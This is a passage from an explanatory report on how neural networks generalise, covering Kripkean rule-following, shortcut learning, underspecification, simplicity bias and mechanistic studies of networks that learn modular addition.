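We can call 28 a mistake only by comparing it with what the network's makers intended. The sceptic can question their intention just as he can question the woman's. They chose finitely many examples, wrote a finite description and judged finitely many outputs, so he can ask what makes it true that they meant addition by "addition". A longer specification would only give him more words to reinterpret. More research on the network won't answer him, because his question is about its makers.

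Engineers can work despite this, as arithmetic teachers do, because people who have learned to add agree about 19 + 19. A more common problem is that engineers haven't decided what a network should do with some inputs. A team that wants a cat detector may never have considered lion cubs or cartoon cats, in which case there is no intended answer for the detector's output to match.

### The procedure

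Two networks can compute the same function in different ways. To add numbers below 57, one network might store every sum while another calculates it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network's success at a task doesn't show how it carries the task out. They think behaviour can still narrow the possibilities, especially if researchers examine odd cases and where performance breaks down. They also doubt that there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts. An account of individual activations and an account of larger components can both be true, and which is more useful depends on the researcher's purpose.

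In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies distinguished three ways a system can relate to a rule. It *conforms* to the rule if its outputs match what the rule requires. It *explicitly represents* the rule if it contains a statement of the rule and retrieves that statement to work out an answer, as a program with a database of capital cities might. It has *tacit knowledge* of the rule if its outputs come from an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and it contains no statement of the rule.

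Budding applies this distinction to language models. Her classifier of cats and dogs conforms to both the ear rule and the pupil rule as long as pointy ears and slitted pupils go together, so we can't tell from its conformity which rule guides it. W. V. Quine raised a similar problem in 1970 for Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. If several sets of rules fit what speakers say, and the speakers can't state any of them, it is unclear what would make one of those sets the one that guides them.

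Davies's answer depends on what he calls causal systematicity. Budding illustrates it with a toy network that answers "Paris" to prompts about the Eiffel Tower and "Berlin" to prompts about the Brandenburg Gate. The network may have memorised each prompt separately, or it may process all the Eiffel Tower prompts through one shared component, which Davies calls a causal common factor. The answers are the same either way. But if researchers alter a shared component, all the Eiffel Tower answers should change and the Brandenburg Gate answers should stay the same, whereas if they alter one memorised link, only one answer should change.

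The same test applies to cats and dogs. Suppose one component responds to ear shape and produces all the "cat" answers. Changing its state from "pointy" to "floppy" should then turn those answers into "dog", whatever the animals' pupils look like. This shared cause explains why the network's answers fit the ear rule and lets us predict what will happen when someone interferes with the network. It also gives us some reason to expect the network to treat a new picture the same way if the picture activates the same component. A record of past answers doesn't give us that reason, because it is equally compatible with memorisation.

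Davies himself denied that networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge. He required inputs of the same kind to share an identical property that triggers the same process, but in such networks the pattern of activations for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar patterns are enough. Language models represent words with related meanings as nearby points, which makes similar processing likely. Her weaker condition seems reasonable, since Davies's would class a network with a look-up table even if interventions affected the two quite differently.

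Whether language models meet even the weaker condition is an empirical question. Budding relies mainly on experiments in which researchers edited a fact in GPT-J, an early language model, and found that the change usually carried over to paraphrases. She calls this evidence preliminary, partly because later researchers found that edits to other parts of the model worked about as well.

Bikić and Mukherjee doubt that networks represent anything about the world. They argue that training only requires a network to fit its target function, so its weights need not correspond to anything outside the network. They compare networks to pigeons trained to "diagnose" breast cancer, although the birds have no concept of illness. This argument shows that a network could succeed without a structure of the kind Davies describes, but it doesn't show that any particular network lacks one.

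Even a clear common factor would not settle what a network's internal states and outputs are about. Scottish Fold cats have folded ears, so a network that relies on ear shape may label one "dog" while its ear component works as it always has. We need to know what the states and outputs are about to decide whether to describe the network as wrong about cats or right about ears.

### What its states and outputs are about

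In philosophy, a state's *content* is what the state is about. Williams and colleagues distinguish the content from the *vehicle*, which is the internal component or pattern that carries it. For example, a direction in activation space might be a vehicle whose content is pointy ears. Interventions can show that a vehicle affects the output, but researchers also need a theory of content to say what the vehicle represents.

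In one kind of theory, what a state represents depends on its causal role inside the network. In the simplest version, a state represents whatever reliably produces it and affects the output through it. Williams and colleagues report a widely shared requirement that the network must use the information a state carries.

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes a stop-sign detector that can fail when a few bits of coloured tape are stuck on a sign, though people still recognise the sign easily. Cappelen and Dever point out that the failure is a misclassification only if the network really was a stop-sign detector. If what the network represents depends on what it responds to, then it was detecting some complicated pattern of pixels all along, and its output is correct because the taped sign lacks that pattern. In that case, the detector works well but detects something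 other than what the engineers intended.

This description is useful to an engineer who wants to predict the next failure, but under it almost nothing counts as an error. The theory that dispositions fix meaning has a similar problem with the man who forgets to carry. On more careful theories, a component has the *function* of carrying certain information and can fail to perform it. Anyone who holds such a theory has to explain what gives the component that function, and the explanation may lie outside the network.

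Cappelen and Dever think that content comes largely from outside the network. They contrast neural networks with a short program that checks whether 5,009 is prime by trying to divide it by every whole number from 2 to 5,008. The program's output means that 5,009 is prime because to be prime is to have no such divisor. The calculations inside a large network rarely offer such a clear explanation. They suggest that looking for one is like examining the threads of a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable, when its value depends on how people use it.

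Their main example is SmartCredit, an invented network that assesses borrowers. They adapt a theory of names that Kripke developed separately from his work on Wittgenstein. On that theory, a name refers to a person because someone once gave it to him and others passed it on, even if the people who now use it have false beliefs about him. For SmartCredit, training takes the place of the naming. People labelled past borrowers "high risk" or "low risk" and scored the network on how well it matched the labels. This history makes its output about risk, and so does the bank's use of that output. If SmartCredit labels a safe borrower high risk, it has made a mistake about risk, whatever pattern in the data led to its answer. Similarly, the detector that misses the taped sign has made a mistake about stop signs.

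But the training history doesn't always pick out a single property. Suppose a programmer accidentally labels three safe borrowers, A, B and C, "high risk". If the content is the property that all the cases labelled "high risk" share, SmartCredit detects people who are high risk or are A, B or C. If it is the property the programmer meant to mark, SmartCredit detects high risk, but then the theory relies on an intention, which the sceptic can question. Cappelen and Dever treat this as a choice between versions of their theory. In such choices, they prefer the version that would give the people interpreting the system the most knowledge.

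Cappelen and Dever also discuss a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training, until it often disagrees with the original labels. It may have become better than its makers at finding cancer, found a more useful medical category, or begun tracking some meaningless feature of blood chemistry. They suspect that such cases often have no predetermined answer, and that the answer may depend on how people come to use the system.

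Their theory explains error better than a simple causal theory, but it is less useful for predicting what a network will do. A detector can be about stop signs, in their sense, even if its internal processing depends on a visual cue that a strip of tape can remove, so knowing that its output means "stop sign" is no reason to trust it on an unfamiliar road.

A different approach starts from Wittgenstein's view that people come to follow rules together by sharing training and a way of life, and by correcting each other. A network carries out its calculations without this background, so the standard for its outputs has to come from what people do. The taped sign is still a stop sign because drivers treat it as one and would correct a learner who drove past it. If a network does something its makers didn't want, more detailed instructions will help only up to a point, since people and machines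 can interpret those differently too. The makers also need to show it how people act in many situations and correct what it does.

This explains where the standard comes from without assuming a special fact inside the network or its makers. But corrections are finite, like any other record, so a network can satisfy every past correction and still do something unwanted next time. A new kind of case may also have no established practice yet. Wittgenstein wrote in *On Certainty* that "our rules leave loopholes open, and the practice has to speak for itself." If a city starts projecting temporary stop signs onto the road surface, drivers may disagree about whether they have to obey them. Until people settle that, neither "stop" nor "drive on" is the correct answer for the detector.

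## Which rule does training select when several fit?

There are 16 possible four-bit inputs and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 yes-or-no functions on them. Labelling 12 of the inputs leaves 2⁴ = 16 functions that fit the labels, one for each way of labelling the other four.

The labels fit all 16 of these functions equally well. Suppose a learner guesses the four missing answers. One of the 16 functions matches the guess on all four inputs, four match it on three, six on two, four on one, and one on none. On average the guess is right on two of the four inputs, no better than tossing a coin, and the same is true of every other guess. In the 1990s, Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert proved general versions of this result, now called no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over all possible intended rules, every learning procedure does equally well on inputs outside its training set.

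Trained networks nevertheless do well on many new inputs. The no-free-lunch theorems allow this because they give every function equal weight, and most functions are patternless ones that nobody would want a network to learn. A training procedure can do better than random guessing if its inductive bias favours the sort of rule that people tend to intend. If the bias favours some other rule that also fits the training data, training will produce that rule instead.

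### How gradient descent can pick a shortcut

A network with only two weights can show which rule training selects when several fit. It computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Its two training inputs are (1, 3), labeled +1, and (−1, −3), labeled −1. Its designers want it to answer according to the sign of the first coordinate. The second coordinate is a shortcut, with the same sign as the first in both examples but three times the magnitude.

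With squared error as the loss, each example contributes (w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)². Any pair of weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 therefore fits the training data perfectly, but such pairs can disagree about the input (1, −3), where the two coordinates conflict:

| Weights | Score for (1, 3) | Score for (1, −3) | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.1) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
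| (0, 0.333) | 1 | −1 | 0.111 |

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. A small change in w₂ always has three times the effect of the same change in w₁, because the second coordinate is three times as large. So if both weights start at zero, w₂ stays three times as large as w₁ throughout training. With a step size of 0.01, the first step takes the weights to (0.02, 0.06). They stop changing when w₁ + 3w₂ reaches 1, at (0.1, 0.3). The trained network gives (1, −3) a score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and outputs "no", although the intended answer is "yes".

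Among all the weights that fit, (0.1, 0.3) has the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent starting from zero selects these weights, even though the loss has no term favoring small weights. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) note the same behavior for a related model in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, counts such implicit preferences of the training algorithm among the main questions of deep learning theory.

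The result depends on the units, even though changing them leaves the information in the examples the same. If the engineers record the second coordinate in units 30 times as large, the 3 becomes 0.1. Training then ends near (0.99, 0.099), and the conflicting input, now (1, −0.1), scores 0.98. In general, if the shortcut is s times as large as the intended feature, the conflicting input scores (1 − s²)/(1 + s²), so its score has the same sign as the larger feature.

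The result also depends on the starting weights. Like (0, 0), the weights (0.9, −0.3) give both training inputs a score of zero. Training from there adds the same (0.1, 0.3) and ends at (1, 0), which is the intended rule. If the engineers added the distinguishing input (1, −3) to the training set with the label +1, only (1, 0) would fit all three examples, so the starting point would no longer matter. A larger network would still have many ways to fit these examples.

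### Why many networks continue in straight lines

Inductive bias also determines what a network does with inputs far outside the range of its training data. Many networks are built from rectified linear units, which compute [wx + b]₊, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. With a single input x and one layer of units, the network computes

f(x) = c + Σ vⱼ[wⱼx + bⱼ]₊

Each unit switches between zero and a sloping straight line at one threshold, x = −bⱼ/wⱼ. Since there are finitely many units, there is a largest threshold. Beyond it, each unit remains either zero or a straight line, so their sum is a straight line.

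For example, the network

f(x) = [x]₊ + 2[x − 1]₊ + 2[x − 2]₊

equals x² at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and between those points it is never more than 0.25 away. Beyond x = 2, however, it is the straight line 5x − 6. At x = 10 it gives 44 instead of 100, and at x = 100 it gives 494 instead of 10,000. More units could make the fit between 0 and 3 as close as anyone liked, but the network would still end in a straight line.

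The argument extends to networks with many inputs and layers. Along a ray from the origin, the input is t·v for a fixed direction v and a growing number t. A unit in the first layer receives t(w·v) + b, which is linear in t, so the unit switches at most once. After the last of those switches, the inputs to the second layer are also linear in t, so each of its units can switch at most once more. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the output eventually becomes linear along every ray.

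*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that networks trained by gradient descent quickly become linear outside the training range. For extremely wide two-layer networks, it proved that the slope along any straight line out from the origin approaches a constant, with a difference that shrinks in proportion to one over the distance from the origin. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly (R² above 0.99), so the networks failed to continue the quadratic, cosine and square-root functions they had been trained on.

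The networks could extrapolate linear functions, but only if the training data covered enough directions. Errors were much larger when some coordinates were always negative in training or one never varied. Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why shortcuts do harm. If every camel in the training pictures is in a desert, the data don't cover the direction in which the desert disappears and the camel stays.

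How a network extrapolates also depends on its type of unit. When Xu and colleagues replaced the rectified units with ones that square their input, a two-layer network extrapolated a quadratic function correctly. A four-layer network did not, because the extra layers produce higher powers of x. The networks that extrapolated well in these experiments did so because their design already resembled the intended rule.

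### Are networks biased towards simple rules?

Many researchers think networks generalise well because they are biased towards simple functions. To test this, they need a measure of simplicity. A yes-or-no function of seven bits has 128 possible inputs, so listing its outputs as a string of 128 zeros and ones describes it completely. A standard compression method can shorten the string if it contains repeated patterns, and the shorter the result, the simpler the function.

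In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) applied this measure to untrained networks with random weights. The networks had two hidden layers of 40 rectified linear units each and could express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ functions. Every function that appeared with high probability was simple.

Some property of the networks other than this bias might have caused the good generalisation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the strength of the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used ten-layer networks with a smooth S-shaped function instead of rectified units. In these networks, a wider spread of random starting weights weakens the bias.

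With a narrow spread, the probability that the network started with a given function of complexity K was roughly proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the two effects cancel and the network was about equally likely to start at any level of complexity. With a wide spread, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that the network was far more likely to start with a complex one.

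Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set, and choosing one of them at random did no better than chance on the test. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex targets. This is good evidence that the bias matters, because both kinds of network had the same targets and the same amount of data.

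Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. The training data rule out functions that don't fit but leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. If random weights produce one fitting function ten times as often as another, the first is still ten times as likely after training. This would be exactly true if engineers drew random weights until they found some that fit. Gradient descent gave approximately the same probabilities in the seven-bit experiments, and earlier comparisons found the same for several other datasets and network designs.

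The calculation is only possible for small problems. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs also did worse when Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias, but the researchers couldn't calculate the probabilities of individual functions for those tasks. They expect training to add other biases, and think these probably account for much of the recent progress in large language models.

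### Simple for which network?

Some rules are simple to state but hard for a network to learn. One example is parity ("Answer yes if an odd number of these bits are 1"), which *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes as a long-standing standard hard case for gradient-based learning. The compression measure has a different weakness, since it depends on the order of the 128 answers, and a string with an obvious pattern in one order can look random in another. Likewise, whether "grue" needs a longer definition than "green" depends on the words a speaker starts with.

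The network's design affects which rule training selects, too. *Sometimes less is more* describes earlier work that traced simplicity bias to particular components, including the nonlinear step in each layer, and later work that chose this step to produce a bias towards complex functions. It also describes experiments on transformers, the design behind most language models. Their simplicity bias is so strong that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which the transformers failed to learn the intended function. Depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also affected which rule the bracket-classifying networks learned.

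If no single bias suits every task, engineers might look for one that suits theirs. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) automates the search for a nonlinear step that makes a network generalise better. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) distinguishes the roles that simplicity bias plays in different types of image task, whereas earlier work had mostly treated it as a general benefit.

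Even if everyone agreed on what "simple" meant, the simplest rule that fits might not be the intended one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that vision probably has no trivial solution, because it took millions of years to evolve and has puzzled engineers for decades. If a very small network does well on such a problem, even on held-out data, it has most likely found a shortcut. The paper suggests checking a dataset for shortcuts by training a small network on it.

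### How the amount of data changes the choice

One might hope that more data would eventually rule out every shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a theory of when this happens and when the opposite does. They treat learning as finding the shortest way to record the training labels. The total length, in bits, is

L + N·d

where L is the length of the rule, N is the number of examples, and d is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule predicts imperfectly.

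Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and costs another 0.3 bits per example, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and predicts perfectly. The colour rule gives the shorter record until 0.3N reaches 900, which is at 3,000 examples. After that, the shape rule is shorter. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than five. The networks were meant to use the digit's shape, but its colour also predicted the answer in training, though less reliably. The networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and switched to shape when they had more.

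In a second set of experiments, the pictures also had small watermarks at the edge. The watermarks helped predict the label in the training data, but a network had to memorise many separate patterns to use them. This time the networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks as the amount grew. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

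More data from the same sources can therefore lead a network away from the intended rule, if a more complicated rule predicts the training labels better. Adding data from sources where the shortcut fails helps more, because it raises the shortcut's average loss.

Marty and colleagues measured L by training networks on one feature at a time and adding up the extra prediction loss while the networks were still learning it. A "simple" rule is thus one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The theory can predict when a network will switch between two rules once someone has measured L for both, but it doesn't explain why one is easier to learn. It also assumes that a network uses one feature at a time, whereas the networks in the experiments shifted gradually and used a mixture near the switching point.

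### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

In the two-weight example, the starting weights determined whether the network learned the intended rule. Large networks usually start from random weights, so repeating the training on the same data can produce a different rule. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many networks that do equally well on in-distribution tests. These networks may behave very differently on data outside that distribution.

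A standard model of epidemics, which has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D, illustrates the problem. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data fix only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with a period of 4 days gives a growth rate of 0.25, and so does a rate of 0.35 with a period of 10 days. But at the peak, about 15% of the population is infected in the first case and about 36% in the second. Because both cases fit the early data, fitting those data more accurately would not show which forecast is right.

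D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in image recognition by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

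The copies also disagreed more on photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Pairs gave different answers to 51% of these, compared with about 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some increase is expected, because networks that make more mistakes have more chances to disagree. But the copies' accuracies also varied more than random mistakes would explain, so some copies were better than others on the unusual photographs.

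The same study covers networks intended for practical use. Ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues also made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, and trained them to judge how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well on the standard test. The researchers then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions.

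D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a shortcut improves accuracy on the ordinary test. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so it may have contained information that the picture of the skin did not. A retrained network would probably use the ink again, because one that ignored it would score lower. When training is underspecified, the intended rule may score as well as any other, and engineers can then select it without losing accuracy if they have a test that distinguishes it from the other rules.

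### Shortcuts in photographs and X-rays

Photographs contain many shortcuts because objects tend to appear in typical places. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Networks trained on standard photographs also rely heavily on surface texture, so they may label an image of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

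A network's design can block a particular shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that the network that told stars from moons by their location had connections from every pixel to every unit. A convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over the picture, could not have taken that shortcut, though it could still have counted white pixels.

The best-known medical case is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), a study that used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Knowing where an X-ray came from was therefore enough to make a fair guess at the diagnosis.

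Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. AUC is the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays by hospital alone gave 0.861.

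The fall in Indiana is weak evidence by itself, since only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia and the uncertainty ranges from 0.745 to 0.885. The results within single hospitals are stronger evidence. The network scored 0.931 on the combined test, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone, where knowing the hospital could not help. Another network, trained to identify the source of an X-ray, was right for more than 99.9% of those from the NIH and Mount Sinai, so the X-rays certainly contained that information.

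To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets with equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals and varied only how common pneumonia was in each. When they made it about ten times as common in one hospital as in the other, the networks did better on new X-rays from the same mixture than networks trained on balanced data. The advantage did not carry over to X-rays from Indiana. The difference in pneumonia rates was therefore enough to produce a misleading improvement, although other differences between the hospitals may have contributed to the original result.

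### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still contain the intended feature. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson showed this in 2022 with networks trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land, and the networks often misclassified birds shown against the other background. The researchers then froze all but the last layer and trained a new last layer on a small set of pictures in which the background no longer predicted the bird. Accuracy on the unusual combinations rose sharply, to about the level of methods designed to prevent shortcuts from the start.

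The earlier layers had not changed, so their activations must already have contained the information about the birds, but the original last layer had given too much weight to the background. The two-weight network can be repaired the same way. If the engineers add (1, −3) with the label +1 and (−1, 3) with the label −1, the second coordinate no longer predicts the label, and the best-fitting weights are (1, 0).

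The method works only if the network has already learned the intended feature. Engineers also have to know about the shortcut and collect examples where it fails, and the new last layer may learn another shortcut from those examples. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data could help earlier. A network that has already learned the features needed for the intended rule should need fewer examples to switch to it.

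### When a feature that people can't see is useful

So far, this report has counted a network's reliance on an unintended feature as a failure. Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that some of these features may look like mistakes only because people can't perceive them. His main evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give the wrong answer. In a famous case, a change too small for people to notice led a network to label a picture of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

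Errors on adversarial images can come from features that people cannot perceive but that help a network predict the right labels. Researchers had first assumed that the errors came from random quirks of the training set. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on adversarial images, with labels that looked wrong to people, and these networks could classify ordinary new photographs well. When they instead removed the imperceptible features from a training set, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

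Buckner thinks this reopens Goodman's question of which properties support predictions. W. V. Quine had answered that evolution shaped people's sense of similarity to pick out useful properties, such as green rather than grue. But this justifies relying on human perception only because it has worked. If a network finds other properties that predict better, the same reasoning supports using them. Buckner's example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. He speculates that it may have relied on patterns too complex for people to grasp, spread along the whole protein.

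A predictive feature can still be an artefact, meaning something that the method of observation adds. A lens flare in a photograph gives real information about where the light is, but there is no flare in the scene. Buckner used to have visual migraines on a particular cycle route, where sunlight flickered through the trees. The jagged shapes he saw predicted perfectly that he was in that forest, but they weren't part of it. However, features that people can't see can also be real, such as the colours some birds see in each other's feathers.

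Buckner proposes several ways to tell artefacts from real features. Researchers could identify which design choices produce a feature, check whether networks of very different designs also find it, and test whether changing it has the effects they would expect. Each helps, but much still depends on what the network is for, as the X-rays show. Some included a metal token specific to the hospital. The token is a real object, and networks of many designs could learn to use it, so agreement between them wouldn't expose the problem. Neither moving the token nor erasing a shadow from the X-ray would affect anyone's lungs. But doctors rightly rely on shadows because pneumonia causes them in any hospital, while the token only shows where the patient was.

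Buckner accepts that whether something is an artefact depends on what people want to use it for. If scientists want a network to predict how proteins fold, a pattern that nobody understands can be part of a correct solution, as long as the predictions hold for new proteins. If engineers want it to label animals as people would, "gibbon" is the wrong answer for the panda, even if the pattern behind it helps with other photographs.

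## When a network learns to add, has it learned addition?

Kripke used addition as his example because everyone agrees about the rule and nobody can work through all its cases. Researchers have trained networks on a version of addition with so few cases that a computer can run every one, then worked out how the networks compute their answers. Language models also add, but people can give them sums far longer than any in their training data.

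### Addition as rotation

To add modulo 113, you add two numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which leaves a remainder of 13, just as three hours after eleven o'clock is two o'clock. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small one-layer transformer on 30% of them (about 3,830) and tested it on the rest.

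The network soon gave the right answer to every training pair but did badly on the others. It had memorised the training answers, and the rule it had learned was one of a vast number that fit those pairs but are not addition. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called "grokking". According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

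The training examples alone can't explain the change, since the memorised answers already fit them perfectly. Nanda and colleagues also used weight decay, the penalty on large weights, and found that grokking didn't occur without regularisation of this kind. They divide training into three phases. The network first memorises its answers, then gradually builds a general method alongside them, and finally loses the memorised answers as weight decay shrinks the weights that store them. Test accuracy jumps only in the last phase, after the general method has formed.

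The method turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding b means rotating the point further, which the network does with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

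cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Adding 113 to a sum increases the angle by 113w = 2πk, which is exactly k turns, so a sum of 126 lands on the same point as 13. The network therefore never has to divide or work out a remainder.

Consider 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1. Each step is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, so 5 has the coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 has (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, and the second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is two steps round the circle, so the right answer, 2, gets the highest score:

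| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, the steps are much smaller. At k = 1, the answers next to the right one score 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network widens this gap by adding up scores from several frequencies. The one that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 52, neighbouring answers are 166° apart, so a neighbour of the right answer scores −0.97. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer totals 5 and its neighbours about −2.

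Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's weights and activations. They also showed that the network used them. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

Other networks have learned the same trigonometry. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained an image generator to take pictures of two letters standing for numbers and draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. They withheld both orders of each test pair from training, so the generator couldn't reuse the answer to the reversed pair. It still grokked, and its activations matched the angle identities. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain where the frequencies come from. Each unit of a two-layer network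 starts with several frequencies, and one comes to dominate, depending on how strong and well aligned each is in the random starting weights.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the rotation method the Clock and described a second method, the Pizza, in networks trained on addition modulo 59. The Clock has to multiply a's coordinates by b's, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism. When Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, the network instead took the point halfway between a and b:

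cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

This midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of the line depends only on a + b. The network finds the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, much as someone might work out which slice of a pizza an olive is on. The score for c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor doesn't depend on c, so the right answer still scores highest, but its lead shrinks when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Modulo 7, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 5 + 1. On a twelve-hour clock the method can fail completely, because some pairs are exactly opposite. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Networks make up for this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left one Pizza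 network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of pairs right, compared with 91.4% with three.

Researchers can also use the extra factor to tell the two methods apart. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, while the Clock formula explained only about 75%.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency picks out a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer belongs to every group.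 The groups are approximate because a prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, disputes the original distinction. The team downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the first layer after attention arranged the pairs in the same disc, as expected if the network averages the two points. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

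This dispute is partly about how abstractly to describe a procedure. But whether a layer holds a rotated point or a midpoint is a factual question, and researchers disagreed about it even for a tiny network whose weights they all had.

### Checking every case, and proving the rest

The dispute about procedure doesn't affect whether the network adds correctly modulo 113. Anyone can run all 12,769 pairs, and if every answer is right, the learned rule matches the intended rule on the whole domain. The network then can't be following a rule like quus, because no untested inputs remain on which such a rule could differ from addition.

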